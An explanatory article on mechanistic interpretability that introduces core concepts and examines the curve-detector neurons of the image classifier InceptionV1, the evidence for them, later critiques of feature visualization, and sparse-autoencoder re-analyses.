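# Curve detectors, induction heads and indirect-object identification as model cases for interpretability

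## Features, circuits and exemplars

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. Engineers choose how to train a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody chooses those numbers for a purpose. Testing a network from outside shows how it behaves on the inputs tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal computation that produces the behaviour.

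*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces interpretability back through Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 pictures of image-network filters to Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations. The modern field took much of its shape between 2020 and 2022, when three studies, one of an image classifier and two of language models, provided the worked examples that many researchers have since learned from.

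### Networks and their parts

The basic unit of a neural network, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to a constant and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on then outputs

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

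A neuron's output is called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the one before. Activity in an earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. Because it is a convolutional network, each neuron applies the same weights to a small window at every position in the image and responds to the same pattern wherever it appears. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, such as five by five, with one weight for each relative position. According to Distill, the online journal that published the first of the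 three studies, the network has around 10,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time.

Transformers, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a different layout. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, from the bottom of the network to the top. Attention heads move information along the text: at the current token, a head weighs up the positions so far and copies in a mixture of what they hold, with matrices inside the head settling where it looks and what it copies. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) consist of ordinary neurons and work on one position at a time. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream and leave the rest of it in place. Writing h for the stream, one layer does this:

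h after the layer = h before it + attention output + MLP output.

Applying the rule at every layer makes the final vector the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the components added. (A normalising step between layers rescales the vector, but analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.) Because the contributions add up, a researcher can ask how much a particular head contributed to the result, which is much harder to ask in a network where each layer replaces the previous layer's output.

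At the end, the transformer converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of being the next token. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, which is why many experiments report a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

### Features, circuits and superposition

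Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened Distill's series on circuits. *Zoom In* defines a feature as a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, and identifies features with directions in a layer's activation space. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For instance, Olah and colleagues found a neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 that detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its receptive field with wheel detectors at the bottom. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read that arrangement off the weights.

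The meanings of "feature" and "circuit" have since changed. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal role, so that turning it up or down changes the related behaviour, and they allow the nodes of a circuit to be whole attention heads or MLP layers. Allowing larger nodes matters a good deal for comparing the famous cases, because a circuit of image neurons is a claim about individual weights, while a circuit of attention heads is a claim about routes between much larger components. The claim about routes can be correct even if we don't understand how each component works inside.

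Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 in the InceptionV1 layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When researchers generated images to excite it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle look that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to their programme. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them has 25 possible meanings and can't be interpreted by itself.

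"Zoom In" explains neurons that respond to unrelated things by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Its evidence is a car detector whose feature is spread, in the next layer, over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, later layers can still tell them apart, and the network needs fewer neurons. Geometry also helps, because an n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

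The price is interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of every active feature that overlaps with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out how much this costs. The smallest case has two features, f₁ and f₂, sharing a single number h. Let neither feature ever be negative, and store them with opposite signs:

h = f₁ − f₂.

When only one feature is active, a ReLU recovers it exactly, from h for f₁ and from −h for f₂. Errors arise only when both are active, and they become negligible as the features grow rarer. A linear readout of h can account for at most half the variance of either feature. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, and the readout is nonlinear.

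Superposition is less settled as an explanation of real networks than its popularity suggests. The cat-and-car neuron shows that polysemantic neurons exist but does not, by itself, show what causes them. Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons also appear when a network keeps its features at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, with no crowding. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

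### Ablation and activation patching

Knowing what excites a neuron does not show whether the rest of the network uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the network. In ablation, the blunter method, they remove a component's contribution and check whether the network performs worse. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but this choice is arbitrary because the output may never be near zero in normal operation. A common alternative is to replace the output with its average over many inputs.

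Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate a problem with ablation using the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations carry many facts about this prompt, such as that the sentence is English, that it concerns a place, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these facts may make the answer wrong, and the experimenter cannot tell which fact was involved.

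To isolate one fact with activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer at the landmark's name, with the saved Louvre activation. Everything the two prompts have in common stays the same. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the logit for "Rome" is normally 5 higher than the logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt and 5 lower on the Louvre prompt. If the patch moves the difference from +5 to −3, that activation accounts for 8 of the 10 points that separate the prompts. The experimenter repeats the swap at each layer and position to map which activations affect the answer. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead show where the model keeps track of the language.

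The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run shows which ones the model needs to keep answering "Rome". Putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run shows which ones are enough to bring "Rome" back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show how a component can be necessary without being sufficient. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", where a neuron fires only if it receives both words. Restoring only the head's output in a run on random words has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on presenting these methods to non-experts, says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but in the Nobel example the output stays unchanged even though the head carries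 relevant information. The opposite failure occurs when either of two components can produce the answer on its own. Breaking just one leaves the answer intact, so neither appears to contribute.

One refinement, path patching, restricts a swap to chosen routes between components. As Heimersheim and Nanda state, all these patching experiments support claims only about the model's behaviour on the kind of prompt used. If a circuit was found on sentences of one template, further tests are needed to show whether the model also uses it on other sentences.

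### Exemplars and the natural-science proposal

People learn what a good explanation of a network looks like mostly from examples, not from definitions and tools alone. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of this kind of learning in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a postscript dated 1969, he conceded that he had used the word "paradigm" too broadly, and he separated the whole body of beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares from one item within it, which he renamed the exemplar. Exemplars are the "concrete problem-solutions that students encounter from the start of their scientific education", such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum in physics. Kuhn also included solutions that working scientists find in journals, so a research paper can be an exemplar.

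Kuhn started from the observation that students can read a chapter, understand it perfectly, and still be unable to do the problems at the end. They make progress when they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Until then, the law f = ma doesn't help them much, because it takes a new form in each application. For a falling body it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), and a pendulum needs an equation in angles. Working through the standard cases teaches students to find the forces and masses in a situation they have never met. Research advances in a similar way. Galileo studied balls rolling down one slope and up another. Huygens treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli then found the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the water as though it were Huygens's pendulum.

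Along with the technique, students absorb standards for which questions are worth asking and when an answer counts as finished. Much of this stays tacit. Kuhn observed that scientists can agree that a Newton or a Lavoisier permanently solved a problem and still disagree about what made the solution so good. Learning tacit standards from exemplars is efficient but risky, because a community can adopt the weaknesses of its model cases as readily as their strengths.

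In 2020, Olah and colleagues drew on Kuhn to argue that interpretability was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to evaluate results. Researchers from machine learning wanted benchmarks that score interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues argued that both kinds of test tend to measure whether a method is useful, and that researchers could also ask whether its findings are true. They proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, by making empirical claims about it that could turn out to be false.

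Claims about a whole network are hard to get exactly right, so in "Zoom In" (2020) Olah and colleagues recommended making claims about very small circuits. Anyone who understands a circuit of a few neurons should be able to predict what will happen when someone edits its weights, and testing can prove that prediction wrong. Their first example was curve-detecting neurons, and they gave seven separate arguments that the neurons do detect curves. They acknowledged that a true statement about a dozen neurons explains little about what the model does overall, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. The proposal depends mostly on that hope, which had little evidence behind it in 2020. They also acknowledged that they had only anecdotal evidence for a companion claim, that the same features and circuits recur across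 different networks.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) still describes work on language models as arguably "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field never was, because it inherited its concepts and methods, mainly from computational neuroscience and connectionism. In the comments, Sharkey grants that the verdict depends partly on which neighbouring field one compares it with, and one commenter suggests saying simply that the field lacks good paradigms. Kuhn's postscript makes the disagreement less sharp. By 1969 he held that even the rival schools of an immature science have paradigms of a sort, and that the kind of paradigm changes as the science matures. A field can therefore have exemplars without agreed foundations, and interpretability has clearly acquired some.

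Three exemplars stand out. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, studied from 2018 to 2021, are neurons that respond to curved edges at particular angles. Induction heads, described in 2021 and 2022, are attention heads that raise the probability of token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text. The indirect-object circuit, published in 2022, is the set of attention heads that lets the language model GPT-2 small complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". For each, the questions are what its discoverers claimed, what evidence they had, and how much of the claim held up when other people tested it.

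## Curve detectors in an image classifier, 2018 to 2021

In mid-2018, Chris Olah noticed that a group of neurons in InceptionV1 all respond to the same kind of curve, each at a different angle. He and his colleagues at OpenAI expected to understand the group in about a week, but they spent months on it and eventually wrote working curve detectors by hand.

The researchers chose curves because their field disagreed about whether neurons represent anything a person could name. Most accepted that the first layer of an image network contains Gabor filters, which detect edges at particular angles. Many doubted reports of neurons for ears, cars or faces, and suspected that such neurons really respond to textures. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, so a sceptic might accept that neurons detect them. They are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons are close enough to the input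 for a researcher to trace every connection back to the pixels. Finding curves in natural photographs is still a hard problem for conventional computer vision, yet InceptionV1 learned to detect them while being trained only to label images correctly, for example with the right breed of dog.

In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah recalled a respected colleague saying that all interpretability research was "bullshit". He was so thorough partly because he wanted to answer people like that.

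### Ten neurons and four claims

The curve detector family has ten neurons, all in an early layer called mixed3b. (Researchers write neuron 379 of this layer as 3b:379.) Each fires most strongly for a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. The family excludes neurons for shapes that merely contain curves, such as circles and spirals, and neurons for straight lines and sharp corners.

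"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. The team made four claims:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neurons fire, not something else that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the neurons respond to a wide variety of curves, across many radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neurons have no second job, so they are not polysemantic.
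- Family: between them, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments in "Zoom In" that these neurons detect curves. Four rest on how the neurons respond to images optimised to excite them, photographs, drawn curves, and gradually rotated images. The other three rest on the weights. They concern how earlier neurons feed the curve detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person can write replacement weights that do the same work. Several of the response tests are standard in visual neuroscience. None of the seven arguments is specific to curves, and the team meant the list as a general set of methods for checking what a neuron does.

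### How the neurons respond

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, the result was always a curve, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety among the images. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so these images support the causal claim in a way that photographs can't. But the method finds only what activates a neuron most strongly. A neuron could produce perfect curves under optimisation and still fire weakly for something quite different. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah described these images as useful variable names for neurons, not as decisive evidence.

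To see how the neuron 3b:379 ordinarily behaves, the team studied its responses to ImageNet, the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. The neuron's value before the ReLU averages about −200. It is above zero, which means the neuron fires, in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are exponentially rarer than weak ones. Curves like the one in the feature visualization produced the strongest activations, and curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle produced weak ones. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without curves, and the most negative values mostly from curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's orientation.

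Many of the photographs that activated neuron 3b:379 most strongly were of clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team calculated how much each earlier neuron contributed to 3b:379 before the ReLU, by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the weight connecting the two. They turned these contributions back into pictures, which showed the curves in the photographs, and concluded that the neuron was responding to the curves.

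One member of the team then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves at an opposing orientation. The team had drawn equal numbers of images from each band of activation so that rare strong responses were as well represented as common weak ones. The labels matched the activations well at the top of the range, but lower down, he had labelled many images that made the neuron fire as "no curve". When the team visualized what earlier neurons contributed to the curve detector's response to these images, many turned out to contain faint curves that he had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. The team suggested that in such cases the neuron was better than a human at spotting curves. That may be right, but many of the earlier neurons respond to curves themselves, so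 the visualizations are a weak check on the human labels where those labels conflict with the hypothesis that the neuron detects curves.

The usual way to score a detector is a precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real curves that cause firing. The team explained that they didn't publish one because strong firing is so rare. Once they weighted the labelled images by how often each activation level occurs in ImageNet, most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Even a small rate of labelling mistakes among that enormous number of images would make recall mostly a measure of those mistakes. The reason is fair, but there is still no figure for how many clear curves the neuron misses.

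They used a different measure, the contribution to the neuron's expected activation, which multiplies each activation level by how often it occurs:

expected activation = Σ (activation level × probability of that level).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires at 10 on ninety of every thousand images and at 500 on two. The strong firings are 45 times rarer, but they contribute 1,000 to the total activation, against 900 for the weak ones. Because later layers multiply activations by weights, each level's share of the total is a reasonable guide to how much it matters to the rest of the network. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The labels alone can't distinguish that from a minor second function, and purity has the weakest support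 of the four claims. Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments don't rule out some other stimulus that makes the neurons fire rarely or weakly.

The evidence on orientation is cleaner. When the team rotated photographs that excite one curve detector, its response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve while the response of the detector for the neighbouring orientation rose. Drawn curves gave finer control, allowing the team to vary radius and orientation together. The best drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling the shape in, made little difference.

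Tightly curved drawings excited a neuron over a wider range of angles than gentle ones, because a circle contains a curve at every orientation and a straight line contains none. The team also drew sharp angles to test whether the neurons responded to any shape that points the right way. These produced some response, which was strongest where both arms lined up with the preferred curve and grew steadily as the team rounded the corner into an arc. Straight edges at a neuron's preferred orientation also made it fire weakly, which makes sense if an edge is a curve of infinite radius.

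### Fragility, combing and gaps

In the same drawings, changes in angle or curvature that a person can barely see changed the activation by several standard deviations. The team called the detectors fragile and had found the same problem as early as the network's second layer. They had varied only two properties of a drawing, and they expected a search over all the pixels to reveal worse fragility. The claim of generality therefore holds for broad changes of style but not for every small change of shape.

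Curve detectors also fire a little more when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The team named this effect "combing", and it appears in many networks, including ones trained on pictures of places. Nobody could explain it, and the team did not favour any of three possible explanations. Real curves often have such lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face, so the network may have learned to use them. Combing might also help the neurons take part in detecting fur. Or it could be a side effect of how the network builds edge detectors, with no use of its own.

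The ten neurons do not quite cover the full circle of orientations. A plot of their responses by angle has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve features in the layer with a method that is not limited to single neurons. The claim that the curve detectors form a family covering all orientations is therefore roughly true of the layer, but less true of the ten neurons that the team picked out.

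In the next layer, it is less clear which neurons count as curve detectors. Neuron 4a:406 looks like an upward-facing curve detector, but it also responds to curves at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, so it makes more sense as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The team gave it as an example of how subjective naming neurons can be.

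### The circuit in the weights

The team studied the network's weights to learn how it computes a curve, which the response tests do not show. Summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Rohin Shah described how Gabor filters combine into rough precursors of lines. These combine into lines and small early curves, which then combine into the full curve detectors in mixed3b.

In the last step, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a full detector. When the two have the same orientation, strong positive weights form an arc in the grid, with small negative or zero weights around it. The arc has the shape of the curve that the full detector responds to. A long curve is made up of short ones, so when a long curve appears in the right place, early detectors fire all along it, at positions where the weights are positive. Olah and colleagues described the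 neuron as checking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to the full detector through a similar arc of negative weights, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits it. The early detectors also fire weakly for curves turned by 180 degrees, which the team called echoes. The full detectors don't, probably because of this inhibition. A curve turned the wrong way would excite the full detector slightly through the echo but inhibit it much more through the early detectors for that orientation.

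Leaving out the line detectors and other minor inputs, the computation for a full detector with orientation θ is

curve(θ) = max(0, Σ W(φ→θ, p) · early(φ, p) + b),

where φ runs over the orientations of the early detectors and p over the 25 positions. W is positive along the arc when φ is close to θ, and negative along it when φ is opposite.

The other detectors in the family use the same pattern, turned to match their own orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, treat this as an instance of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

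f(g·x) = g·f(x).

Here x is a patch of image, f(x) is the list of ten activations, and g is a rotation. Rotating the image by one step moves each activation along to the next neuron in the list. For this to happen the weights need a matching symmetry. If T turns each detector into its neighbour, then

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)),

with the grid itself rotating too. Convolutional networks have this symmetry for shifts of position because engineers built it in. InceptionV1 learned the symmetry for rotation by itself. It is only approximate, since ten evenly spaced detectors would sit 36 degrees apart and leave no gaps.

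The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters. Shah and Olah both estimate that its symmetry reduces the number to be understood by a factor of about fifty, which leaves roughly a thousand.

The circuit may be less neat than it looks. The diagrams in the equivariance paper show four detectors 90 degrees apart, which the team acknowledged choosing for their clean weights and even spacing. The weight grids are also approximate. InceptionV1 passes its signals through a narrow intermediate layer between the early and full detectors, and the team multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) defend this shortcut because neurons in such narrow layers are often polysemantic, but they also give a case where it misleads. Some neurons detect object boundaries by responding both to a change from fine texture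 to smooth surface and to the reverse. When the weights are multiplied, the two cases cancel, and fine texture appears to have no influence on a neuron that depends on it. Voss and colleagues also say that they generally study the largest weights and don't know how much the many small ones contribute.

Some neurons in the next layer detect circles by combining curve detectors whose curves face inwards around a centre. Others combine curves that face away from the centre, a shape the team called an evolute. Small curves form small circles early in the network, and large curves form large circles in the same way further on. Other neurons use curves to detect spirals and three-dimensional shapes. This counts against the idea that the ten neurons merely correlate with curves, because it would then be odd for the next layer to combine them into circles.

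The equivariance paper also tests a prediction. Olah and colleagues expected that if the families of neurons they had found in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should appear in a network designed to have such families. They trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, in which they forced half the neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. It classified images very poorly, but at the corresponding layer it had learned curve detectors, as well as counterparts of the families for object boundaries and for partings in fur. The evidence comes from only one network, and the researchers matched the neurons by appearance. Still, they had raised the worry that qualitative researchers can fool themselves, and the experiment directly tested whether they had done so.

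### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

The most demanding of the seven arguments was to replace the learned weights with weights set by hand. Olah described the result in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a 2020 conference. The team wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up from edges to curves. According to Shah's summary, the person who set the weights did not look at the original network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then tested the hand-set and learned neurons on drawn curves and found that they respond in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

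Writing the weights by hand is a strong test because a vague explanation would fail it. Someone who sees an arc of positive weights may say that the neuron assembles small curves into large ones, and be wrong that this is enough to explain its behavior. The behavior might depend mainly on the small weights, or on a delicate balance that the explanation omits. A program written from that explanation alone would then produce neurons that fire at the wrong things. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah called hand-written weights "a very high standard" for understanding, and said they can even replace the part of the original network they imitate.

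Shah reports that the artificial detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures. This matters for the claim of generality, because the natural neurons are useful on photographs largely because they ignore colour and texture. The hand-written version captures how the network assembles the shape of a curve but misses some of how it ignores everything else. Matching responses also cannot prove that two networks work the same way internally, since different programs can give the same output. That argument has to rest on reading the original weights, and the two kinds of evidence together are stronger than either alone.

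### The standard of evidence

Researchers who took the curve work as a model learned to test one small claim in many ways. Shah wrote that the third source of evidence often convinced him, and then he found three more. Olah and colleagues thought the combined evidence met the standards of neuroscience, a field with long experience in deciding what a cell responds to. However, the seven arguments are not fully independent. Three depend on reading the same weights, and the pictures that helped to explain away the labelling errors come from the same technique as the feature visualizations. The drawn curves and the hand-written network are the most valuable tests, because each could have failed even if everything else looked right.

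The team tested whether they could predict the effect of editing a circuit by using the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1, which handles left-facing and right-facing heads along separate paths. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. The seven arguments about the curve detectors establish what ten neurons compute and how, but none measures how much the network's final answers depend on those neurons.

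Studying the curve detectors also took a lot of work. In his 2020 slides, Olah counted about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 or so neurons as quite well understood, but most of those had been studied far less than the curve detectors. A year later he told 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. He hoped that symmetries like the fifty-fold one would close part of the gap. Shah wondered whether language models would have such symmetries.

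### The claim of universality

"Zoom In" claimed that the same neurons and circuits turn up across networks, which would make months of work on ten neurons easier to justify. Olah and colleagues compared the alternative to a world in which every species has an unrelated anatomy and few people would dissect anything but humans and a couple of farm animals. Researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new network if the claim held in its strongest form. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them.

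The evidence was that the team had found curve detectors, and one other family of simple neurons, in several networks. These included AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, which have different designs, and models trained on Places365, a collection of scenes without the cats and dogs common in ImageNet. The team called this evidence "anecdotal" and explained how it could mislead. Two neurons in different networks may fire on nearly the same images but detect different things, such as fur texture and dogs' bodies. A proper test would first establish what several features are, as the team had done for curves, then find those features in many networks, and finally show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

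By 2021 Olah was stating the case for universality more boldly. He told 80,000 Hours that networks with different designs end up "literally learning the same weights", and that he found the recurrence of circuits more remarkable than the recurrence of features. He added that the features of networks trained on different pictures diverge in the later layers, and that extending the idea to the brains of aliens was "purely supposition". That same year, Shah still judged universality the most speculative of the main claims and saw no direct support for it. The team had planned three articles on curve detectors, covering their behaviour, their circuits, and a comparison between models. The first two were published, but Distill's list of articles in the series doesn't include the third.

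## Curve detectors re-examined, 2021 to 2026

After *Curve Circuits* appeared in January 2021, other researchers challenged feature visualization, one of its main tools. Others went back to InceptionV1 with methods that do not treat the single neuron as the basic unit.

### Feature visualization as evidence

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, based the causal claim largely on feature visualization. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the method's pictures can be completely wrong about a neuron. They replaced a unit in InceptionV1's last layer that responds to feathers with one that uses a small classifier to detect whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image. The new unit copies the original feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images. Feature visualization uses only synthetic images,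 so it produces a donut for a unit that does not respond to donuts in real photographs. By making similar changes across the layer, they could make the units' visualizations show any picture, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they manipulated the visualizations without a classifier. Optimised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so they added a signal that is zero over the natural range of activations and dominates above it. Feature visualization then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in the network's accuracy.

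The curve team studied a network that nobody had manipulated, so a test by Geirhos and colleagues on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant. They visualized the last-layer units, each of which stands for a known class. In each layer, they then compared the activity caused by these images with the activity caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

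They also proved a limit. A visualization approximates the input at which a unit's response f is highest. Someone who knows only where f peaks and bottoms out, and the values there, can always guess the midpoint for a new image x, with an error of at most half the range:

|f(x) − guess| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that, for neural networks in general, no cleverer prediction rule is guaranteed to do better, because for any rule there is another network with the same extremes on which the rule fails. Of the kinds of function they considered, only constants and linear functions of one variable can be predicted exactly from their extremes.

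The proof applies to someone who has only the visualization, but the curve team had six other arguments. The layer-by-layer test covered class units at the end of the network, so it doesn't show that visualizations of neurons in mixed3b mislead. The drawn curves are better evidence of causality, because a simple drawing of an arc contains no clock or wheel that could be the real stimulus.

The claim of purity, that the neurons respond only to curves, is more open to challenge. The curve team used feature visualization to confirm that photographs labelled "no curve" contained faint curves, but Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method to explore, not to confirm.

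### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a network stores features in superposition, the useful directions in its activation space are combinations of neurons, and someone has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns them from examples. It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a longer list f of feature activations, and rebuilds x from that list. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the two steps in a general form. With a ReLU they are

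f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|.

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second penalizes feature activity, with a strength set by λ, which pushes most entries of f to zero.

A small example with invented numbers shows why this can undo superposition. Suppose a certain curve always drives two neurons to 3 and 4, and all feature directions have length one. Two features, each aligned with one neuron, rebuild the pattern perfectly with a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One feature pointing along the pattern also rebuilds it perfectly, with a penalty of only 5. The penalty is therefore lower for directions that recur in the data, whether or not they line up with neurons. Researchers still have to check what each direction responds to, because the loss doesn't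 measure whether people can understand the features.

### The missing detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with five-by-five filters, where earlier work had found the curve detectors concentrated, and gave the dictionary eight times as many features as the branch had neurons. Most positions in a photograph are background with small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to how active they were. Gorton also had to repair the PyTorch copy of the network, because small differences in a normalisation step had changed its behaviour significantly.

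Gorton identified curve detectors by repeating the original team's test with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons. Others filled several gaps in the original family by responding most strongly to orientations where none of the known neurons peaked. Gorton shows the new orientations on radial plots without listing the angles, and shows only some of the new detectors.

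Some of the missing detectors may have been hidden in neurons that respond to curves at two orientations, which the curve team called "double curve" neurons. Gorton's autoencoder split one such neuron into three main features: a detector for each curve and a leftover feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ. As λ rose, the leftover feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This would be expected if the network represents the two curves separately and the neuron helps represent both.

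Other neurons also split into separate features. Gorton found that a neuron in the early layer conv2d1, which researchers had been unable to classify in 2020, contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. A mixed3b neuron that detects boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

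Gorton describes this as a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey. The new curve detectors have also passed fewer tests than the original ten. Gorton examined their responses to photographs and drawings and made feature visualizations, but did not trace the weights that build them or write a replacement by hand. Still, the tests with drawn curves are good evidence that the new features exist. The new method still finds the family of curve detectors and makes it more complete, so we can no longer assume that looking at neurons one by one will find every member.

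### A set of detectors or a single loop

There may be no correct number of curve detectors, even if the original catalogue was incomplete. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activations trace a closed loop, and an autoencoder can divide that loop into any number of pieces.

The loss function even rewards finer divisions. If a dictionary has four directions (right, left, up and down), a point at 45 degrees on a circle of radius one needs two of them at 0.71 each, for a total penalty of 1.41. Adding a direction at 45 degrees lowers the penalty to 1. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added features, with room for dozens. In one of their simulations, a common continuous feature took up so many dictionary entries that an autoencoder with 100 million entries learned only 3 million distinct features. However,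 when they varied the strength of the toy features as well as the angle, the autoencoders largely stopped making these finer divisions. They left open which case describes real networks.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this piecewise solution from one in which a compact group of features spans the whole manifold, a smooth shape such as a loop or a curved sheet. Olah had suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that continuity is a reason to speak of one multidimensional feature instead of several that occur together. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days probably belong to one continuous feature. Curves fit that description well, since a curve at an intermediate angle partly excites both neighbouring detectors. But Olah also noted that the same object can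 be described as an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, so the choice between the two descriptions is partly a matter of convenience.

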